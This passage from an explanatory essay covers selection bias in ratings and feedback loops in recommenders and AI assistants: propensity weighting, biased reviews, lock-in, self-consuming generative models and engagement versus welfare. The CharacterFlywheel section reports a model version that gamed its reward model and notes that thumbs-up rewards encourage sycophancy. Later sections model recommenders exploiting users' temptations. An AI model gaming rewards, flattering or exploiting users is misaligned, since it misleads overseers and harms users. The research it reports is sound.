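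Suppose the service wrongly estimates that dissatisfied viewers rate with probability 0.2. It then weights each of their ratings by 5 instead of 10, so those ratings represent only 25 viewers, and the estimate falls to (250 + 50) / 100 = 3.0. A common variant divides by the sum of the weights, here 75, instead of the number of viewers, and gives 4.0. This is closer to the true average than the visible 4.4 but still too high.

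If dissatisfied viewers never rate, weighting cannot correct the bias, because they leave no ratings to weight. The service's 20 five-star ratings represent 50 viewers. The other 50 could think anything, so the true mean could be anywhere from 3 to 5. Schnabel and colleagues therefore require every propensity to be above zero.

Another problem is that very low propensities make the estimate unstable. If each of the 50 dissatisfied viewers rates with probability 0.01, each of their ratings gets a weight of 100. Assuming satisfied viewers contribute their expected 250 to the sum, the estimate is 2.5 when no dissatisfied viewer rates, which happens about 61% of the time. It is 4.5 when one does (about 31%), and at least 6.5, on a five-star scale, when two or more do (about 9%). These estimates do average 3.5, but a service that has only one set of ratings can't rely on the estimate it gets.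 Schnabel and colleagues suggest that it may be worth deliberately overstating the smallest propensities, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

They also name doubly robust estimation, which Dudík, Langford and Li described in 2011, as a promising next step. It starts with a predicted rating for every viewer and uses the weighted ratings only to correct the predictions:

(1/N) × (the sum of all predictions + the sum of (y − prediction)/p over the ratings received)

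Suppose a model correctly predicts 5 stars for satisfied viewers but predicts 3 for dissatisfied ones, who would give 2. The predictions for all 100 viewers add up to 400. Five dissatisfied viewers rate, each one star below the prediction and with a weight of 10, which subtracts 50. The estimate is therefore 350 / 100 = 3.5. If the predictions are right and the propensities wrong, the estimate is still 3.5 because there are no errors to correct. The method is called "doubly robust" because only one of the two needs to be right. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 3 and a propensity of 0.2 for dissatisfied viewers, the estimate is 3.75. The method also usually produces steadier estimates, because a large weight multiplies a prediction error instead of a whole rating. For viewers who never rate, the estimate depends entirely on the predictions.

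### Does the correction work?

Schnabel and colleagues first tested the weights on a complete table of film ratings, which they built by filling the gaps in a real dataset. They hid 95% of the table, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to remain visible than a four-star one, and used the remaining ratings to judge several sets of predictions.

One set of predicted ratings was perfect except that it gave 5 stars to many films that users would give 1 star. Another made the same number of mistakes, but only on films that users would give 4 stars. The first set is worse, with a true average error of 0.102 stars compared with 0.026 for the second. But the unweighted estimates reversed the order, at 0.011 for the first and 0.173 for the second, because the films that people hated had hardly any visible ratings. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

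They also tested predictions on real ratings of randomly chosen items. On the Yahoo data, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. For a second dataset, they asked 290 online workers to shop for a coat, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The error on this dataset fell only from 1.202 to 1.093. They estimated the propensities for Yahoo from 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, which they set aside for this purpose, but for coats they used characteristics of the shoppers and the coats. That may explain some of the difference, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

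Later work is more cautious about using the weights without random data. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, point out that most public datasets contain no randomly shown items, so estimates of the propensities are noisy and the weighted results vary widely. They also found that a very small number of items that the existing system shows very often can distort a comparison between new systems. One system may do better on most of the feedback but worse overall because the other does well on those few items, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The test then favors systems that resemble the old one.

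One remedy is to sort the feedback into groups with similar estimated propensities (the probability that a rating is observed) and assess each group, instead of weighting each rating individually. A rough estimate is often good enough to put a rating in the right group. Compared with standard testing, this method brought the ranking of systems closer to their ranking on random items, by 14% on the Yahoo data and 40% on the coat data.

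Data collected by showing people random items would solve much of the problem, but companies are reluctant to do this because most of the items will be a poor fit. According to *Self-Sampling Training and Evaluation for the Accuracy-Bias Tradeoff in Recommendation* (2023), most correction methods are hard to try out in commercial systems because they need particular data, model designs or training procedures.

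### Reviews by people who chose to buy

Reviews also influence who buys next, and so who writes the next reviews. *Learning from Reviews* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies when customers can still tell whether a product is good.

In their model, a product's quality Q is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). A customer who buys it gets

θ + ζ + Q − price

Here θ is how much the product appeals to the customer before they buy it, and ζ is what they find out only by using it. Customers can't see Q, so they use earlier reviews to estimate the probability that the product is good, and buy if they expect to gain.

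Acemoglu and colleagues give a simple case in which the product is bad and free, ζ is always 0, and θ is spread evenly between -1 and 1. Buyers press "like" if their utility is 0 or more. If everyone believes the product is good, everyone takes it, and half of the reviews are likes. If everyone believes it is bad, only people with a positive θ take it, and all of the reviews are likes. The reviews improve as the product's reputation gets worse because only the people inclined to like it still take it.

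Customers can correct for this if they see every earlier decision in order, because they can then work out what each reviewer believed when buying, and so what sort of person would have bought. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that customers eventually learn the truth as long as the keenest customers would buy even a product they knew to be bad. Otherwise a run of poor reviews can stop all purchases, leaving no new reviews to correct a mistake.

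Most sites show only a summary, such as the percentage of likes, which is not always enough. In another of their examples, half of the customers are keen (θ is about 1/2) and half are reluctant (θ is about -7/8). The product is free, ζ is equally likely to be about -7/4, -1/4, 1/4 or 7/4, and every buyer leaves a like or a dislike. Keen customers always buy, and three quarters of them like the product whether it is good or bad. Reluctant customers buy only if they are at least 7/8 sure that it is good. Half of those who buy like it if it is good, and a quarter like it if it is bad.

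| Product | What customers believe | Likes per 100 reviews | Likes per 100 visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Good | Bad | 75 | 37.5 |
| Bad | Good | 50 | 50 |
| Bad | Bad | 75 | 37.5 |

If customers knew each product's true quality, the bad product would have the higher share of likes among its reviews, 75% compared with 62.5%. A customer who sees only this percentage may never learn which product is better. Counting likes per visitor solves the problem in this example, because visitors who leave without buying then lower a product's score. When customers know the quality of both products, the good one gets 62.5 likes per 100 visitors and the bad one gets 37.5. Online shops could publish this figure, since they record visits that don't end in a purchase.

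The example depends on customers falling into two very different groups. If θ follows a more ordinary pattern, such as a bell curve, customers can learn from the percentage of buyers who leave each kind of review, as long as the site counts leaving no review as one of the kinds. Customers also learn faster from more detailed summaries, so a breakdown by number of stars is better than an average, and separate figures for different groups of customers are better still. But offering more rating options can backfire if it changes what people mean by each option.

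All of this assumes that customers know how tastes vary in the population and draw correct statistical inferences from ratings. Real shoppers and simple recommenders mostly rely on the average rating. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Besbes and Scarsini showing that people who rely on averages overestimate quality, though simple rules of thumb can correct the error. *Reviews and Self-selection Bias with Operational Implications* (Chen, Li and Talluri, 2019) also finds an upward bias in a model of buyers' choices, and the bias is larger for niche products. A recommender that treats such ratings as a measure of general quality will offer niche products to people who were right to avoid them.

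### Thumbs and replies in AI conversations

A person chatting with an AI system usually sees one response at a time, reacts to few, and chooses when to react. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *CharacterFlywheel* how this affected their training of a model at Meta for AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

They built 15 versions of the model, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. They tested each of the later versions for seven days on a random group of users while another group kept the existing model. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly the average user engages, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much people engage when they do engage.

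Random assignment makes these comparisons much more reliable than comparing users who picked different models. But depth still has a selection problem because it leaves out users who didn't engage, so a model could raise it by driving away the least interested people. Breadth would fall in that case, which is a good reason to report both. Neither measures whether users were better off.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict how users would react to a response, for example with a thumbs-up or by continuing the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for these two signals largely agreed with their main reward model. They still decided against using them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

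- **Delayed feedback.** Users often don't react to an early clarifying question, even if it helps, and save the thumbs-up for the final answer. The thumbs model therefore favoured long answers over questions. (Cursor's Composer had the opposite problem, because its reward made questions too attractive.)
- **Friendly endings.** People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common. Rewarding this encourages sycophancy, which OpenAI had already encountered with an update to its GPT-4o model.
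- **Uneven ratios.** The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs a good deal between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the use, without judging the response.
- **Carry-over.** The predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little on the latest response.

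Propensity weights could help with some of this. The company can measure how often people react at each point in a conversation and give less weight to thumbs at the end. But weights can't replace reactions to clarifying questions if users never give any, and they don't help with carry-over, where a user reacts to something earlier in the conversation. Whether a user continues the conversation can be observed for everyone, but it is harder to interpret. Someone may write again because the answer was wrong, or leave because it was exactly what they needed.

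Version 12 failed after reinforcement learning pushed the model hard towards responses that the reward models scored highly. The reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's responses above the old version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. A second reward model, trained on conversations with Meta's own staff and contractors, preferred the new version only 43.7% of the time. In the test with real users, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also rose sharply around this version. The model had learned to score well on one reward model in ways that did not carry over to users in general. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning, and aim to keep the win rate below 65%.

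They kept the thumbs-up and continuation models only to help rank several generated responses to a real user's message, so that the best can serve as training examples. The team also limits each character, however popular, to 3% of the conversations in the training data and requires at least 10% to be the opening exchange of a conversation.

The main reward comes from trained annotators who compare pairs of responses. They judge every pair they receive, so this data doesn't depend on who feels like reacting. But they are judging what other people would find engaging, and they often disagree. Nie and colleagues had three annotators assess each pair. Training raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting a randomly chosen annotator's verdict from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%. They conclude that unanimous verdicts are the better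 test of a reward model, which is reasonable if the disagreements are mostly careless mistakes. If the disagreements reflect real differences in taste, testing on unanimous pairs also introduces selection bias, because it leaves out the responses that some people like and others don't.

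## Feedback loops when a system retrains on what it chose to show

Ratings can be a biased sample both because users choose what to watch and rate and because the system chooses what to show them. The system gets feedback mostly on what it shows, trains on that feedback, and then decides what to show next. An early mistake can therefore keep it from collecting the feedback that would have corrected the mistake.

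### How one unlucky trial can lock in the worse option

Suppose option A satisfies 50% of users and option B satisfies 60%. A recommender tries each option once, then always shows the one with the higher success rate so far. A succeeds and B fails with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In that case, A's success rate may later fall towards 50% but never reaches 0, so the recommender never shows B again and B's rate stays at 0.

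In that case, every later user loses 0.1 on average. This happens 20% of the time, so the expected loss is at least 0.02 per later user, or 20,000 over a million users, and the total keeps growing as more users arrive. The true figure is higher because other starts can also end with A. For example, both options fail their first trial with probability 0.2. If the recommender breaks ties at random, A then succeeds first about 45% of the time and B again stays at 0, which adds about 0.009 to the expected loss per user.

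In Komiyama and Noda's model, learning stalled because experts followed the recommendation even when it was wrong. Here, users always report honestly, but only about A.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when a "greedy" system, one that always shows the option it currently rates best, gets trapped like this. The danger comes from what they call a decoy, a false model of the world in which the displayed option is the best one and performs exactly as it does in reality. In the example, a world where A satisfies 50% of users and B only 30% is a decoy, because A's record would look the same there. If the system knew that the two success rates add up to 110%, there would be no decoy, since a rate of 50% for A would imply 60% for B.

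If a decoy exists, the greedy system can get stuck on it forever after trying each option once, and its expected regret then grows in proportion to the number of users. Without a decoy, regret grows no faster than the logarithm of that number, but almost any sensible algorithm would solve such problems.

How worrying this is for recommenders depends on how likely the system is to get stuck and how much its users differ. The chance of getting stuck is always above zero when there is a decoy, but it can be very small. Differences between users can help because serving those for whom B is the current favourite produces evidence about B that may carry over to everyone else. Slivkins and colleagues show that a greedy system can succeed this way if users are varied enough and a simple linear formula describes what they like. Under the looser assumption that similar cases have similar results, such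 a system fails for almost every set of true success rates. They also cite large-scale experiments in which greedy systems sometimes did well.

### The loop across many users

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018) simulated the loop's effect on a whole community. They use "algorithmic confounding" to mean the error of treating users' behaviour as if it reflected only their tastes, when earlier recommendations also shaped it.

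Each simulated community has 100 users. Ten new items arrive in every round, and each user picks one item they haven't had before. An item's value to a user is fixed, and on average the user knows 98% of it in advance. The user multiplies this known value by a weight that decreases down the recommended list, and picks the item with the highest result. The tenth item has a weight of 0.16, so a user will pick it over the top item only if its known value is more than six times as high.

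Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender. One ranks items by popularity, another by their attributes, and a third by what a user's friends chose. The fourth uses matrix factorization, which infers a few dimensions of taste from everyone's choices. They also included a random recommender and an ideal one that was given every item's true value to every user. In one set of runs, the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and operated for another 50. In the other, they started after 10 rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

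Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users became by dividing the number of items two users had both chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. If two users have each chosen ten items and five are the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. They paired each user with the most similar user according to the system, then compared the pair's overlap with what it would have been under the ideal recommender.

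With a single round of training, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, overlap rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one, and kept rising without a matching rise in utility. Across the whole community, popularity rankings made users most alike and attribute-based recommendations made them least alike. Matrix factorization and attribute-based recommendations made similar users about equally alike, but matrix factorization concentrated choices on fewer items.

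Greater overlap isn't a welfare loss in itself, since people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. The evidence of a loss is that the users who fell furthest short of the ideal tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their neighbour's. This correlation doesn't establish that the feedback loop caused the loss, because a model with too few dimensions to describe a user's unusual tastes might recommend poorly even without one.

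### Correcting for what the system chose to show

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) illustrates the problem with two film viewers. Both like drama, but one also likes horror and the other science fiction. By chance, the recommender first shows both a drama, and both rate it highly. It then shows them more dramas, gets more high ratings, and infers that they have the same taste.

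CAFL, short for "causal adjustment for feedback loops", is a correction that uses propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that the system would recommend a given item to a given user, based on what it had learned by then. CAFL doesn't have to estimate this probability, because the system itself made the recommendation. With these weights, the data resembles what random recommendations would have produced.

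Ordinary weighting fails if a service never recommends the same film to a person twice, because the probability of recommending it again is zero. CAFL uses the rating from the earlier round instead. This requires a user's response to a film to be the same whenever they see it, although Krauth and colleagues say the method can be extended to tastes that change over time. Every film must also have had some chance of being shown to every user at some point. Even then, CAFL can't supply missing evidence. In the lock-in example, B failed its only trial, and giving that failure a large weight wouldn't show that B is better.

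Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL in two simulations, one based on Chaney and colleagues' model and one fitted to film ratings from the MovieLens website. They compared an ordinary retrained recommender, the same recommender with CAFL, and a version that learned from randomly chosen items. CAFL predicted and ranked items better than the ordinary recommender in both simulations, though learning from random items usually worked better still. In another test with 3,000 simulated users, CAFL had a mean squared error of 1.818, compared with 2.001 without any correction and 1.896 for the best earlier method.

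The results on homogenization were mixed. In the MovieLens simulation, the feedback loop made users' recommendations more alike, and CAFL reduced this effect. In the simulation based on Chaney and colleagues' model, the ordinary recommender produced less overlap than the one that learned from random items, and CAFL increased the overlap.

Chaney and colleagues compared their recommenders with an ideal one, so the extra overlap they found could come from the loop or from the way the model simplifies people's tastes. Krauth and colleagues isolated the loop by keeping the model the same and changing only the data. Their results suggest that the model or the amount of data can matter more than the loop, which weakens the earlier case against feedback loops. However, the loop made predictions worse in both simulations, and this finding is more useful for judging welfare.

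### Why tests on old data favour the old system

Companies and researchers often test a new recommender "offline", on records of what users did with an earlier one. This is cheaper and safer than trying it on real users, but the test favours recommenders that resemble the earlier one.

Suppose the old system showed option A from the earlier example to 90 users and option B to 10. On average, the records contain 45 successes for A (50% of 90) and 6 for B (60% of 10). A recommender that always suggests A matches 45 of these 51 successes, or 88%. One that always suggests B matches only 12%, although it would satisfy more users.

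Propensity weighting corrects the result here. Dividing by the probabilities of showing each option gives 45/0.9 = 50 and 6/0.1 = 60.

Chaney and colleagues warn that this problem affects public datasets that researchers often use. For example, MovieLens recommends films based on patterns in many users' ratings, so similar methods will probably do well on its data.

Jadidinejad and colleagues found a case of Simpson's paradox in the MovieLens data. They scored two recommenders from 0 to 1, with higher scores for placing liked films nearer the top of the list. The first scored higher on the standard test, 0.373 to 0.369, but the second scored higher on 99% of the ratings, 0.350 to 0.339. The remaining 1%, which decided the result, covered four of the 3,449 films.

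They also ranked 104 versions of various recommenders, first with the standard test and then by how well each predicted ratings of randomly selected items. On the Yahoo music data, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.62, so the standard test put about 81% of pairs in the right order. On the coat-shopping data, the correlation was only 0.20, or about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The coat shoppers chose which coats to look at, so that result probably reflects their choices more than a recommender's. Either way, a company that relies on such a test may reject the better system and then collect more data with the worse one.

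### Generative models trained on the outputs users pick

Image generators such as Midjourney offer several pictures for each prompt, and the user picks a favourite. Some of these favourites end up in public datasets that later models can train on. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when this cycle repeats.

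Suppose a model produces bright and dark images equally often, and users who see one of each pick the bright one 60% of the time. Each user chooses between two random images. A quarter of users see two bright images, a quarter see two dark ones, and half see one of each. Bright images therefore make up

0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 55%

of the picks. If the next model trains only on the picks, 55% of its images will be bright. Repeating the process gives 60% after two rounds, 89% after ten and about 99% after twenty. By then dark images have almost vanished, although users would still pick them 40% of the time if they had the choice. If those 40% of picks come from the same people each time, those people have lost the style they prefer.

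In the general model, each output x has a reward r(x), and users are more likely to pick outputs with higher rewards, following the Bradley–Terry formula extended to more than two options. When users choose from a very large number of outputs, each round of retraining changes the probability of x to

new p(x) = old p(x) × exp(r(x)) / (average of exp(r))

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises every round until it reaches its maximum, and that the variance of exp(r) shrinks to zero. The model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs that the original model could already produce. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions relative to each other.

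Retraining on users' picks is closely related to RLHF, which usually penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point. When users choose from very many outputs, t rounds of retraining have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of weight 1/t. The equivalent penalty therefore gets weaker with every round, even though nobody set out to optimise anything.

Mixing in real data prevents the collapse. If two thirds of the training data in the example always comes from the original half-and-half mixture, the share of bright images settles at about 52.5%. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the model can move from the original data. When users choose from four images, the proof applies only if their picks make up less than a quarter of the training data.

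The paper tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 of them, selected using an image classifier in place of users. When the selection favoured images that the classifier recognised as aeroplanes, nearly all of the output became aeroplanes within ten rounds. When it favoured any image the classifier was confident about, the mix of categories still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some categories than others. When real images made up two thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose.

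*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports experiments in which a small amount of real data did not protect a model when some people deliberately selected misleading outputs. The theory assumes that users' preferences stay fixed, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops this assumption and identifies drifting preferences as another risk.

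### Evidence from real platforms

Simulations can run a feedback loop for as long as researchers like, without the friends, advertisements and search results that also influence real users. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations of shopping and music listening, users who relied more on recommendations had more varied choices at the end of the run. But when the researchers held that reliance constant, each user's choices became less varied as the run went on, under every recommender. Demand also often became concentrated on popular items, though this depended on the recommender and the market.

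In another simulation of online shopping, some recommenders made shoppers much more alike, while others made them slightly more different (*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, 2025). So even in simulations, feedback loops don't always homogenize users.

Results from real platforms are even more mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues review studies in which recommendations broadened what each person consumed but concentrated overall demand, and others in which they narrowed what people listened to. Large political studies also disagree. One found no short-term effect on attitudes, while another found that chains of recommendations led to more extreme content. These studies don't confirm a slow decline like the one in Barlacchi and colleagues' simulations, but they can't rule it out either, because they are usually short and depend on what platforms allow.

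For AI assistants, the most direct evidence comes from Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. They begin with a model in which an assistant and its users try to estimate an unknown number. The assistant learns from what users believe and reports a combined estimate. Each user treats this as independent evidence, although it already includes their own belief, so the same evidence gets counted repeatedly. With M users, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer if

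M × (assistant's trust in users) × (users' trust in assistant) > 1

where trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as no less reliable than one's own. With 100 users, trust slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough.

Qiu and colleagues then examined real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. After the release of some new versions, the range of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly and stayed lower. After others it increased, possibly because people had found more uses for the models. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new version can also change who uses a model and what for. Less varied messages also fall far short of their model's prediction that everyone will settle on a false belief. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in is less likely because people check facts and assistants learn from sources other than their users.

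This evidence mostly measures variety, which can fall because a system has learned what people like or because it has stopped offering them anything else. None of it shows how much welfare users of real platforms lose through feedback loops.

### Exploration and who bears its cost

The direct remedy for lock-in is exploration, and the simplest way to explore is to make some recommendations at random. Suppose the recommender is stuck on A and starts giving 10% of users a random option. Half of them, or 5% of all users, see B. After 4,000 users, B has had about 200 trials, which is enough to give its success rate about a 99% chance of overtaking A's.

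Once B is the favourite, the random slots still send 5% of users to A. The resulting loss averages 0.005 per user, compared with an expected loss of at least 0.02 without exploration. But if the share of random slots never falls, regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of users.

Thompson sampling reduces exploration automatically. The system keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one rate at random from each range, and shows the option with the higher draw. Suppose it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After one success for A and one failure for B, the system still has a one-in-six chance of showing B to the next user. As the evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the system shows the weaker option less and less often. In a simple problem like this one, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

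Both methods assume that users accept what the system shows them, but users are often free to choose something else. Slivkins and colleagues point out that a platform can't force people to try and review a new product, and that most will prefer something familiar or well reviewed. They cite Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) as the start of research on making exploration compatible with users' own interests. Doing so is possible, but it takes more resources and adds complexity.

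One way to get users to try unfamiliar options is to control what they know. Suppose a familiar restaurant is worth 0.5 to everyone, while a new one is equally likely to be worth 0.7 or 0.2, and one visit is enough to find out which. The new restaurant is worth 0.45 on average, so nobody who knows these figures will choose to try it first. Yet a single visit would benefit every later customer by an average of 0.1, because half the time they could switch to a restaurant worth 0.2 more.

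Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the platform's staff have already tried the new restaurant, and that customers can't tell whether they have. If the staff liked it, the platform recommends it to everyone. If they disliked it, the platform recommends it to nobody. If they haven't been, it recommends the restaurant to one customer in ten. A customer who gets the recommendation can expect

(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.08 × 0.45) / 0.18 = 0.59

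where 0.1 is the chance that the staff went and liked it, and 0.08 is the chance that they didn't go and the customer is a tester. Since 0.59 is more than 0.5, the customer does well to follow the recommendation. The platform could send up to half of its customers as testers before the average fell to 0.5 and they had no reason to go.

The scheme works only because testers don't know they are testers. If the platform published everything it knew, they would see that the restaurant was untried and stay away. The platform could instead recruit testers openly, but it would have to pay them or find volunteers who enjoy trying new things.

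With any method of exploration, current users bear most of the burden and later users get most of the benefit, which Slivkins and colleagues note may be unfair. In the restaurant example, each tester loses 0.05 on average. This burden is easier to justify when the same person benefits later, as when a music service tries an unfamiliar genre on a listener who will use it for years, than when the choice is a one-off decision with high stakes. Random slots spread the testing evenly across users. Thompson sampling explores most where the system is least certain, so in a personalised service newcomers and people with unusual tastes may do more than their share.

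## When users' choices differ from what they value

Exploration shows a system what users choose from a wider range of options, but the extra data still misleads if users often choose things they would rather not have. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by behaviour will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone moves it out of reach. Refilling it would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

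Kleinberg and colleagues model a platform whose only aim is to make users as well off as possible, but which can observe only how long they stay. Their model leaves out profit, which many people suspect is why online platforms keep offering users more content.

### A user with two systems

The user watches a stream of items, such as short videos. An impulsive system ("system 1") reacts to each video as it comes, while a reflective system ("system 2") thinks ahead. Only the reflective system's utility counts as the user's welfare. Four numbers describe a visit:

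- **v** is the average value of a video while the user still wants to watch.
- **W** is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one video takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each video, that the user still wants more. Otherwise the user has had enough and gets nothing from further videos.
- **p** is the probability that a video tempts the user into watching the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

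Until users have had enough, they watch 1/(1 - q) videos on average and gain v - W from each. After that they would like to leave, but they can't until a video fails to tempt them. This adds p/(1 - p) videos on average, and each costs them W. Therefore

average session length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

average utility = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

The reflective system also decides whether to open the app. If the average utility of a visit is negative, the user stays away, and both figures are 0.

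The table applies these formulas to four sets of videos, with W equal to 1.

| Videos | v | q | p | Videos per session | Utility per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| More tempting | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| More absorbing | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |

If the platform replaces the original videos with the more tempting ones, sessions more than double in length and utility falls from 9 to 1. A platform that takes session length as a sign of enjoyment would consider this its best result.

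The more absorbing videos also lengthen sessions, but they raise utility to 19. The padded videos might be a long instructional series where a short one would have done. They produce sessions of the same length, so the platform can't tell from session length whether a visit's utility was 19 or 4.

### Why the most engaged users may suddenly quit

Suppose the platform makes the original videos steadily more tempting. When p reaches 0.9, sessions average 14 videos. At about 0.909, they average 15 and the user's utility is 0. If p rises any further, utility becomes negative and the user stops visiting, so engagement drops from its peak to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that if the platform can change only p, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with a utility of 0.

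Quitting protects these users because they know what a visit is worth on average. Someone who underestimates how hard it will be to stop might keep coming back when p is 0.95, watching 24 videos and losing 9 on each visit. The model also leaves out habit, since today's viewing doesn't make tomorrow's videos more tempting. Real users could therefore do worse than the model predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media seemed no less happy, and some seemed happier.

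### When more engagement does help users

For some kinds of content, engagement is a good guide to what users value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more tempting or hold their interest longer while giving them less value per item. When little of the content is tempting and all of it has similar value, choosing the most engaging content can't hurt users much. Suppose p never exceeds 0.1, every set of videos has an average value within 0.05 of 3, and sessions with the best content average 10 videos. Choosing content by session length then lowers the user's utility by at most about 1.3 out of about 20.

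Temptation isn't always bad either, because tempting videos may also be better. Suppose the original videos can be made more tempting, and v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Utility then increases from 10 at p = 0 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55. After that, utility falls, although sessions keep getting longer until p is about 0.94, where utility reaches 0.

Surveys and two signs in users' behavior can help a platform tell which case it is in. The first sign is how many people visit. Someone whose time is worth 1.5 per video instead of 1 would gain 6 from a visit to the original videos but would avoid the more tempting ones. Longer sessions combined with fewer visitors therefore suggest that temptation is lengthening the sessions. The second sign is how users respond when the app suggests a break. Users who are still enjoying themselves will carry on, while those who stayed only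 on impulse will often leave.

The app's design also affects temptation. If each thumbnail on a page has a 10% chance of tempting the user, a page of ten has a 65% chance. In the model, a platform that chooses the number of thumbnails to maximise engagement tends to show more than is best for users, though Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where it shows fewer.

### Different wants can lead to the same choices

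The platform has difficulty with session lengths because choices alone can't show what people want, a general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann analysed in 2018. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) explain in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that behaviour depends both on what people want and on the mistakes they make in acting on it, and that many combinations of the two lead to the same behaviour.

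A man who watches videos until two every morning may love videos and be doing exactly what he wants. Or he may want to sleep and be unable to stop, or he may not realise how tired he will be the next day. His choices even fit the absurd explanation that he hates videos and always picks the worst option. In the Boltzmann model, only the product of β and utility matters, so reversing the sign of both changes nothing. Watching him for another year wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they all predict the same late nights.

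Gorman and Armstrong call the outside premises that rule out the wrong explanations "normative assumptions". One of their examples is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad. Programmers may build in such assumptions without noticing, and a complete list would be far too long to write by hand. Revealed preference also relies on the normative assumption that people make no consistent mistakes.

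### Modelling the mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, replace that assumption with a more realistic one that allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is available now. In a simple version, a reward that is d days away counts for only 1/(1 + d) of its value. A reward of $110 tomorrow then feels like $55, so people take $100 today instead. But $110 in 31 days feels like $3.44 and $100 in 30 days like $3.23, so people plan to wait for the $110, then change their minds on the thirtieth day and take the $100.

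A program by Evans and colleagues infers preferences from the routes that simulated people take to a place to eat. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way, and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop and reaches the café. Both may prefer the café, but only Beth foresaw the temptation. In another example, a person eats donuts on two of three trips and goes to the café on the other. A standard method infers that this person prefers donuts and treats the café trip as random error. Their program gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

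They also asked 120 people to explain trips like Alice's and Beth's. The most common explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it, although the participants had seen earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café.

A probability of 59% isn't much better than a coin toss. It depends on what the program assumes beforehand, and rises if the program treats large random errors as less likely. Allowing for more kinds of mistake also makes more explanations possible. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. A realistic model of mistakes can prevent a confident wrong answer, but the answer often remains uncertain.

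### What a system can do with users' weaknesses

A recommender that understands users' mistakes can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated recommenders that choose one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day and succeed if the user watches it to the end. Each video has five features related to the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The probability that the user finishes the video is

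exp(-a - b)

where a is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and b is the same measure for the user's weaknesses. Watching is worth 10 - 100a to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. A well-aimed cliffhanger therefore does as much for viewing as a good storyline, but nothing for the user.

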